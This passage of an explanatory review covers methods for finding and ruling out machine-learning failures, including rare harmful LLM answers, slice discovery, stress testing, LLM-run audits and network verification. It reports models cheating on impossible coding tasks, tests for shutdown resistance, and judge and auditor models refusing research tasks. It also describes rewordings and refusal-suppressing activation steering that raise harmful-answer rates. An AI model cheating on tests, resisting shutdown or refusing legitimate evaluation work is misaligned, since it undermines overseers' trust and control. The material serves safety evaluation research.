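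*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no example. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general penalty:

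*p*^(α−2) × ∫ (*t* − *p*)/(*t* + ε)^α d*t*, with *t* running from *p* to *q*

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the penalty Wu and Hilton used. With α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about 3.0 in either direction.

They also introduced an estimation method that divides a rare event into more common steps. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

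When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore reasonably prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

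Parulekar and Liu used the same tiny models and artificial inputs, so their results may not carry over to modern systems. Some activations their method generates may not correspond to any possible text. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest events, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of an event with a probability of one in a billion, which gives a typical error of 48%.

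Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from their five models. They made harmful answers more common by shifting each model's activations in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling of that many would usually find no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on another model to recognise harmful answers. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous.

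The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For Phi-4, another of the models, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who had tested only the original question would have badly underestimated the risk.

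To predict the risk from new queries, the researchers estimated the probabilities for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and used them to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the rewordings were divided at random. For nearly every query in the larger group, the smaller group contained another version of the same request. Holding back all 25 versions of some requests would have shown whether the forecasts also work for entirely new requests.

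## Can software find the groups of inputs a model gets wrong?

To fix a model, a developer needs to know which inputs it will fail on, and a forecast of how often it will fail does not identify them. Oakden-Rayner's team learned about the chest drains because a radiologist happened to notice a pattern in the errors. Slice discovery is an attempt to automate the search for such patterns. The software receives a trained model and a held-out test set, but no description of what to look for. It returns groups of examples that are high in error and coherent, meaning their members share something a person can recognise.

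If the data comes with recorded properties, such as a patient's age, software can compare the error rates for each property. Early programs did this, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it works only if somebody has recorded the property that matters. Later methods therefore work from the pictures or texts themselves.

### How Domino works

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, works in three steps. Suppose a network has to decide whether each of twelve pictures contains a boat, and has learned to rely on the presence of water.

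First, Domino uses a second network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the ones in this example have only two, for the amount of water and the amount of road.

| Pictures | Embedding (water, road) | Label | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 boats at sea | (1, 0) | boat | boat |
| 3 boats on trailers | (0, 1) | boat | no boat |
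| 4 cars | (0, 1) | no boat | no boat |

Grouping the pictures by embedding alone would give a sea group with no errors and a road group with three errors in seven pictures. The road group has a high error rate, but most of its pictures are cars that the network got right.

The second step separates them. Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every picture comes from one of several hidden groups, each with its own typical embeddings, labels and answers. A picture's fit to a group is

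P(group) × P(embedding, given the group) × [P(label, given the group) × P(answer, given the group)]^γ

Domino adds up these values over all the groups to get a total for each picture, then adjusts the groups to make the product of the totals as large as possible. The constant γ determines how much the labels and answers count compared with the embedding.

With γ = 2, if all seven road pictures form one group, the fit of a boat on a trailer is 7/12 × (3/7)² ≈ 0.11, because the group contains 7 of the 12 pictures and 3 of those 7 have the label "boat". If the boats on trailers have their own group, the fit is 3/12 × 1² = 0.25. (The embedding and the network's answer are the same for all seven pictures, so they don't affect the comparison.) The fit of each car also improves, from 0.19 to 0.33. Domino therefore splits the road pictures and isolates the three errors. With γ = 1, the two arrangements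 would fit equally well.

The third step describes the group in words. The embedding network learned from captioned pictures, so it can also embed phrases. Domino takes the average embedding of the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The boats on trailers average (0, 1) and all eight boats average (0.625, 0.375), so the difference is (−0.625, 0.625). If "sea" has the embedding (1, 0) and "road" has (0, 1), they score −0.625 and 0.625, so Domino picks "road". Without the subtraction, the best phrase might be "boat".

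*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes two other well-known methods. GEORGE forms clusters within each class, using a two-dimensional version of the tested network's embeddings. It would group the eight boats separately from the other classes and could split them into those at sea and those on the road without looking at the network's answers. Spotlight searches for dense regions of the embedding where the error is high. With the embeddings in the table, it could not separate the boats on trailers from the cars, because they occupy the same point.

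### Tests with planted groups

Researchers need models with known weaknesses to score such methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each consists of a dataset, a model and at least one group on which the model does badly. They produced these weaknesses by making a kind of example rare, making a feature coincide with the label (as chest drains do with pneumothorax), or mislabeling many examples in a group.

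The usual score is precision at 10. The software ranks the examples in a slice by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the planted group. By the researchers' criterion, Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on how the group had been planted.

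However, a much simpler method did better on photographs with planted shortcuts. It sorts the examples by their label and the network's answer, so all the missed boats, for instance, go in one group. It probably did better because a network that relies on a shortcut makes most of its mistakes where the shortcut is missing, so the missed boats are already mainly boats on land.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, made coherence an explicit part of the search. Their method, MCSD, links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. It then chooses a set of limited size that maximises

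(sum of the model's errors on the set) + λ × (number of links within the set)

where λ determines how much coherence counts. They tested it on the 886 cases of dcbench, a public benchmark from the makers of Domino. PlaneSpot, in the table, is another method that clusters embeddings while taking errors into account.

| Precision at 10 | Planted shortcut | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
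| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

MCSD did best throughout, but four or five of the ten examples that should best represent a slice typically came from outside the planted group.

Konforti and colleagues reported much higher scores in May 2026. Their method, CB-SLICE, requires a network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derives its answer from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes the network's wrong answers, finds the concepts that most affect them, and groups the errors by the values predicted for these concepts. The concepts that define a group also serve as its explanation.

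The researchers compared it with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and HiBug2 on the same networks. HiBug2 describes the data with a list of attributes and checks the model's performance on combinations of them.

| Precision at 10 | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds on the wrong background | 5% | 22% | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| Blond men and women with heavy makeup | 0% | 49% | 55% | 63% | 92% |
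| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 20% | 83% | 60% | 70% | 82% |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 5% | 17% | 50% | 44% | 95% |

These figures favour CB-SLICE because its list of concepts already included the causes to be found. The list for the birds included the background, and the list for the digits included "red", the colour the researchers had given most pictures of one pair. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels. A developer who does not know the cause of a failure cannot be sure that the list includes it.

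CB-SLICE found a group of errors that nobody had planted. In these, the network had misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and given the sum as 5 instead of 6.

The scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. Spotlight scored 29% to 43% on dcbench and near zero on three of these four datasets, so a method's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance on a developer's own data.

### What people conclude from a slice

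A slice is only a collection of examples, so somebody usually has to form a hypothesis about it, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", before a developer can act on it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's hypotheses were correct.

The researchers trained a small network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices of photographs in which the network had often missed the object. As a baseline, the researchers also made four random selections of the network's misses for each kind, giving 60 slices in all.

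Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, a student looked at the top 20 photographs, described the group on which the network seemed to do badly, and marked the photographs that fitted the description.

The researchers then searched for photographs of the same object that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on that object in general. They could check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, those for which they found at least 15 suitable photographs.

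| Source of the slice | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random misses | 8.8 | 35% |

Domino clearly helped, but about a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over randomly chosen errors was small enough to be due to chance.

A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct. With the two methods, 60% of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses. The three students describing a slice gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different ones for 30%. This was a small study of students looking at familiar objects, and specialists working with their own data might do better.

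### Why a coherent slice can mislead

These methods look for examples that the model got wrong, so a slice can be an unfair sample of the group it suggests. Suppose a network detects 90% of stop signs overall and also 90% of those in snow. In 200 snowy pictures, it misses 20 signs. The software might return a slice with 16 of these misses and four snowy pictures that the network got right. Someone who saw only this slice would conclude that the network fails in snow 80% of the time. The true rate is 10%, the same as everywhere else, so a company that collected more snowy pictures would be trying to fix a weakness specific to snow that the network doesn't have.

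CB-SLICE's results are particularly easy to misread this way, because it builds its slices only from inputs the model got wrong. Each slice therefore has an error rate of 100%, however well the model does on the group as a whole. In the bird pictures, for instance, the network correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water.

The remedy is to find every example that fits the hypothesis, including those the model got right, and measure the error rate on all of them. Doing this by hand is slow. A keyword search is faster but misses too many examples. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about location.

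In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) used language models to find groups of inputs, an approach they call semantic slicing. The user enters a criterion such as "Muslim", and their program, SemSlicer, turns it into a yes-or-no question about each text. In the most accurate fully automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight varied examples, which then guide a smaller, cheaper model in answering it for the whole dataset. From a collection of online comments, SemSlicer picked out texts about Saudi Arabia and Turkey that didn't contain the words "Muslim" or "Islam".

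The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four datasets that already recorded who or what each text was about. Its average F1 score was 72%, or 76% when a person edited the questions. The models being tested did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, according to the recorded data. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Sorting 6,000 comments by one criterion cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid workers.

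SemSlicer can only test the criterion it is given, which may not be what the user had in mind. One researcher who tried it asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher had wanted texts about imbalances of power, so the program had to sort the data again.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Even if a developer measures the whole of each group, some groups will look bad by luck if enough are tested. Suppose a model gets half of 55 questions wrong, and a property such as "long question" divides them roughly in half. The error rates of the two halves will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone. If the developer tries 41 unrelated properties, the largest difference will typically be around 30 points, even if none of the properties affects the model's accuracy.

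Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure called JANUS to guard against this, and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS starts with a list of properties and half of the test questions. It makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no values among the questions, which breaks any real link with the errors. For each possible threshold, it then estimates what share of the properties with differences above it are there by chance:

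(number of properties / number of decoys) × (decoys above the threshold) / (properties above the threshold)

Suppose that five of 41 properties and four of 100 decoys exceed a threshold of 25 points. The estimated share of false positives among the five properties is 0.41 × 4/5, or 33%, which is above the researchers' 10% limit. Properties that pass must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the other half of the questions.

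To check that JANUS could find a strong pattern, the researchers wrote 160 questions that required looking up a code in a set of tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when they required a chain of three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when they required only one. JANUS confirmed this pattern in five overlapping forms, along with one other.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, although an existing program, SliceLine, found groups with high error rates in both. The model may still have had weak spots there, because in simulations with samples this small, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached a success rate of 80% only for differences of about 36 points or more.

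The decoys added little. Standard statistical corrections for testing many hypotheses gave similar results on the same data, and in simulations with no real patterns, one of them produced fewer false positives than the decoys did. Setting aside some of the data to check what the search finds is more useful.

### Slice discovery for language models

Methods designed for classifiers do not always carry over to language models. *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to decide which tests to run first after a change to a system, notes that one earlier method, EDisa, works only with encoder-only models and classification data. (Encoder-only models, such as BERT, analyse text but are not designed to write it.)

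A person can help the software by confirming which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5, asked for a one-word answer, wrongly placed Montreal further north than London. A developer might suspect that the model associates cold places with the north. The software could then show the developer a similar error, such as the model's claim that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south, and the developer could say whether it fits the pattern.

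To limit the number of such questions, the software selects the examples it classifies with the least confidence. The researchers simulated this on online comments that already had group labels, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 labels, 2% of those available, were enough to identify members of the group with 86% accuracy. A few hundred labels were also enough for comments about women or Christians, but for vaguer groups such as "sad", some versions of the method barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had defined all these groups beforehand, so the experiment did not test whether the method would find a group nobody had suspected.

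### Groups that are not in the data

All these methods divide up or search a set of labelled examples, so they cannot return a group that is missing from the set. If nobody had photographed a boat on a trailer, Domino would have received nine pictures, all classified correctly, and had no errors to group. The rules it learns can assign new pictures to its existing groups, but they can't reveal that the network gets a new kind of picture wrong.

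Groups with very few examples are almost as hard to find. In the earlier test set with five bridges among 10,000 pictures, the three errors on bridges would be mixed in with about 200 others.

Slice discovery also needs correct labels. If doctors have labelled an image of a pneumothorax as healthy and the network makes the same mistake, its prediction matches the label, so the mistake doesn't show up as an error.

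Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security" if their model fails on groups the tool did not find. Semantic slicing is slightly more informative, because a developer who asks for pictures of bridges and gets none learns that the test set lacks them, but the developer must first think to ask for bridges.

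## Can failures be found, or ruled out, where no data has been collected?

When developers have no data for some kinds of input, they can create new inputs and look for failures among them, or try to prove that no input within a given range causes a failure.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

People know about many things that are missing from a dataset, and a firm can pay them to use that knowledge. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in *Beat the Machine* (2011) on two classifiers that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech or adult content. If such a classifier labels a hateful page harmless, the firm usually never finds out.

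Random checks are a slow way to find these mistakes. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hateful and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of the rest. On average, a person would have to check 20,000 pages to find one hateful page it missed, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms. A common shortcut is to check the pages the classifier is least certain about, but this overlooks its confident mistakes.

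The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system began showing the classifier's answer immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of mistake and paid up to 50 cents, with larger payments for mistakes the classifier had made more confidently.

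For comparison, other people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages in this sample and 27% of the pages the workers submitted. For the adult content classifier, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In about a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas the errors in the random sample were mostly borderline cases.

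None of these percentages measures how often the classifiers failed in use, because the workers chose which pages to submit. The comparison also leaves out the time workers spent searching before they submitted anything. But the mistakes they found do seem to have been systematic. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of them, and it did well on the rest. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found different kinds of failure.

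Later projects varied the idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding pictures that image classifiers got wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) helps people more by approximating the model's confident decisions with readable rules, which workers then try to contradict. Someone who read the rule that a large dark triangle in the upper left corner means "steer right" might well have thought of a bridge as a counterexample.

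### Searching for the most likely accident

For cars and aircraft, software can do the searching in a simulator. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ being in *E*

Each *s* is a state of the simulated world, and each *a* is something the environment does, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor. *E* is the set of failures, such as collisions.

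For example, suppose a car approaches a pedestrian. At each step there is a 5% chance that its sensor misses the pedestrian, and a 1% chance that the pedestrian starts to run. The car hits the pedestrian if the sensor fails three times in a row (probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%), or if the pedestrian runs and the sensor fails once (probability 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%). If everything else in the two sequences is equally likely, the search should return the second.

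A reinforcement learning program chooses what the environment does at each step. Its reward depends on how probable those choices are and whether a failure occurs. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the method treats the simulator as a black box, so it needs no information about how the car's network works.

The method has been used in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes testing a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. Their results, including a comparison with the existing system, became part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

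*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work. Realistic simulators take a lot of computation to run, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found failures in a crude simulator and used them to guide the search in a detailed one (*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*). This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than starting the search there.

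The most likely accident is a useful place to start debugging, but its probability can be much lower than the total risk. If a thousand other sequences in the example each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a collision, together they would add 0.1% to the total risk, twice the probability of the sequence the search returned.

### Using the failures of weaker versions

A search program learns from the failures it finds, so it has little to learn from when failures are very rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. After about 300,000 training attempts, a typical version of the robot fell once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would need more than 300,000 further attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

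Earlier versions of the robot had fallen much more often than the final one. The researchers trained a second network on those falls to predict how likely the robot was to fall, given its starting position. To test the final version, they drew many starting positions at random, tried the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, and repeated this until the robot fell.

The predicted probabilities were typically too high because they came from weaker robots, but the search uses only the ranking of positions by danger. That ranking would stay the same if, for example, the weaker version were 1,000 times as likely to fall from every position.

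The search typically found a fall after 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car that had to avoid hitting walls, it took 5 attempts instead of 1,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster than random testing for the robot and 27 times faster for the car.

Uesato and colleagues also tested robots from the starting positions that had caused falls in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one robot, which had learned to stand from those positions but still fell from others. Similarly, the retrained Go program still lost to new variants of the ring attack.

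The predictor can also help estimate how often failures occur, through importance sampling. The researchers tested each position in proportion to the square root of its predicted probability of failure, so a position with 100 times the predicted risk would get ten times as many tests. To estimate the robot's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, they needed 15,000 tests instead of 510,000.

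The method depends on weaker versions failing in similar ways to the stronger one. If training replaces the old failures with a different kind, the predictor may direct the search to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though the method worked well on their two tasks.

### Language models that test other models

A second language model can test a chatbot by simulating its user and surroundings. In a tool called Petri, an auditor model is given instructions about what behaviour to look for. It writes messages, files and the results of simulated actions for the model being tested, called the target, and adapts them as the conversation goes on. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, normally from 1 to 10.

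Tools like this make it practical to test many models in many situations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models from nine providers. Its scenarios came from Petri, from a similar tool called Bloom, and from people who drew on documented incidents. *SpecEval* (2025) generates tests from the statements that developers publish about how their models should behave, including qualities such as empathy that few benchmarks cover. These statements are partial specifications, so *SpecEval* would not test a behaviour that no developer thought to mention.

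Invented situations may also look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to avoid this by starting from an existing conversation. The auditor continues it, posing as the same user, with instructions to write informally and make typing mistakes.

Some evidence now suggests that an audit's results can depend heavily on which model acts as the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test whether Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash would cheat on impossible coding tasks. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the two targets' average cheating scores were 4.8 and 3.9. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, both targets scored close to the bottom of the scale. A developer who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor might have concluded that neither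 model had a problem.

The researchers then gave the auditors a real codebase for inspiration, and the scores of 4.8 and 3.9 fell to 1.3 and 1.8. When they supplied records of how the target had behaved on an existing test of cheating, the scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

Most of the increase also appeared when the auditors saw only the abstract of the paper describing that test, without the records, so they seem to have benefited mainly from an account of how other people had provoked the same failure. No such account exists for an unknown failure. The increase disappeared when the researchers framed the behaviour differently. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on two other behaviours, agreeing to bad code changes under pressure and following harmful instructions. With about 20 audits for each combination, the study could have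 missed modest effects.

Low scores are generally hard to interpret. In pilot tests, Slater and colleagues also looked for more sophisticated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and saw very little of it. The models may rarely behave this way, or the auditors may have been bad at creating situations that would prompt it.

The researchers first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they switched to a panel of three other models. They also had to drop half of the pairs from the analysis of harmful instructions because of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals to act as auditor. The three judges agreed only moderately on how strongly a behaviour had appeared, with agreement scores of 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

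### What limits every search

In any search for failures, a person or a program has to come up with the inputs. Workers who have never seen a certain form of hate speech are unlikely to submit it. An auditor model told to look for excessive agreement would probably not have reported ChatGPT's goblins.

The simulator must also be able to produce the conditions that cause the failure. If Pomerleau had searched in a simulator that put grass beside every road, no choice of route or weather would have produced the swerve at the bridge. Uesato and colleagues searched only the starting positions and race tracks that their simulators could generate.

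Finally, the judge has to recognise a failure. This is easy when a robot falls over, but a judge with only the X-rays would have missed many of the collapsed lungs that Nakamura's team found with CT scans.

A search that finds nothing may therefore just have been a poor search. Ruling out a failure requires a proof.

### Proving that an output stays within limits

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output meets a given requirement for every input in a given range. This can succeed even though the range contains infinitely many inputs.

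Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, that calculates

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the output controls a steering correction that must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because the two differences can't both be positive, but interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it treats the two terms separately.

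Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second term is 0 and the first is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is at least *x*₁, the first term is 0 and the second is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1.

The best current verifiers start with something better than intervals. They place a straight line above each ReLU and keep track of how the line depends on the inputs. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2. Applied to both terms, this gives

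(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the bound is exact without any splitting. Passing such bounds from layer to layer is called linear bound propagation.

The lines usually leave some slack. If the second term is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) instead, the true maximum is still 1 and intervals again give a bound of 2. The lines give *x*₁ + 0.5, which can be as high as 1.5. To reach 1 by splitting, a verifier now has to check four cases, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs to the two ReLUs.

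### Why splitting becomes expensive

Each additional ReLU that must be split can double the number of cases. Ten can give up to 1,024 cases, and 30 can give more than a billion. Verifiers limit the number by using branch and bound. They don't split any ReLU whose input can't change sign within the range, they drop a case as soon as its bound is good enough, and they split only what remains. A wider range of inputs usually leaves more ReLUs uncertain, so verification takes more work.

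Probably no verifier can avoid this growth on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of tasks that translate 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows a method that does. The worst cases may be uncommon, however, and four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 of these tasks, which had up to 100 variables.

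### What verifiers could do in 2026

Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool solves the task by proving the property or finding a counterexample, an input that violates the property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some groups of tasks.

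| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

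The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved all 18 tasks on the largest network, VGGNet16, but failed to solve 77 on the tiny transformers, partly because the people who proposed those tasks had removed the easy ones. The 94% therefore isn't the chance that a verifier could answer a developer's own question. Even VGGNet16 is small beside current language models: Llama-3.1-8B, one of the modest-sized models in the tests of rare harmful answers, is nearly 60 times as large.

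Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of small photographs, where each colour value (0 to 255) could change by up to 2. One network was 83.5% accurate. The verification program α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of the test pictures that no such change could make the network's answer wrong, and ran out of time on 6.6%. A network trained for changes of up to 8 was 57.2% accurate, with proofs for 35.5%.

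A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved only 60.3% of the pictures safe and ran out of time on another 14.3%. If all the undecided cases for both networks were safe, the totals would be about 75% for the wider network and 73% for the other, so nobody knows which is more robust.

Proofs can also be wrong, because verifiers have bugs too. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The proposers had already left out most transformer tasks with counterexamples, so we can't tell from the competition whether ACT was right. On other tasks, ten of its results were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply checkable proofs.

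Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run with rounded numbers. For inputs very close to the limit, the running network may therefore behave slightly differently from the one in the proof.

### Why proofs about known inputs leave out unknown ones

Most of the competition's image tasks require the network to give the same answer for every picture within a small distance of one already collected. Nobody has to label the neighbouring pictures, because changes that small don't alter what a picture shows. In one group of tasks, the changes correspond to moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

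The earlier two-weight network shows how a proof about a range of inputs can miss a failure outside it. Before its repair, the network gave the painted line a weight of 1 and the grass a weight of 2, so it scored 3 on an ordinary road with features (1, 1). If each feature can change by up to 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The score therefore stays at or above 2.7, and because it is always positive, the network steers right for every input in that range. This proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the bridge on which the network fails, which has features (1, −1).

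Widening the range until it includes the bridge doesn't help. The grass feature would have to be free to change by 2, and if the line feature could change by as much, the range would also include (−1, −1), where the vehicle should steer left. The requirement would then be wrong, because it would make the network steer right throughout the range. To correct it, somebody would have to write a specification for steering, and none exists.

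Proofs can cover inputs that nobody has collected if the input is a short list of physical quantities. The competition includes networks that take two to six inputs, such as position and speed, and are meant to certify that a control system stays safe. The required properties must hold for every state within fixed limits, including states that were not in the training data. The winner proved the properties in six of these 12 tasks and found counterexamples in the other six. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the proofs also rely on a mathematical model of how the controlled system moves.

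A camera picture has no such short description, but researchers can supply one by adding a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers and feeds them to the first. In one group of tasks, the pictures show a vehicle ahead and are generated from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Each task is to prove that the first network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true distance. The tasks cover only small ranges of the five numbers, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21. Even a proof for all possible values of the five numbers would cover only the pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on two miles of grassy highway would be unlikely to produce a bridge.

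## Can a system tell which inputs it will get wrong?

Developers who can't find every failure in advance can use selective prediction, which lets a system decline the inputs it seems likely to get wrong and perhaps pass them to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether to give it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rules for balancing errors against declined inputs.

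The system usually answers only if a score, such as the network's confidence, passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a network has to choose "left" or "right" for each of 1,000 road pictures.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Pictures answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
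| 70% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 300 | 4 | 1.3% |

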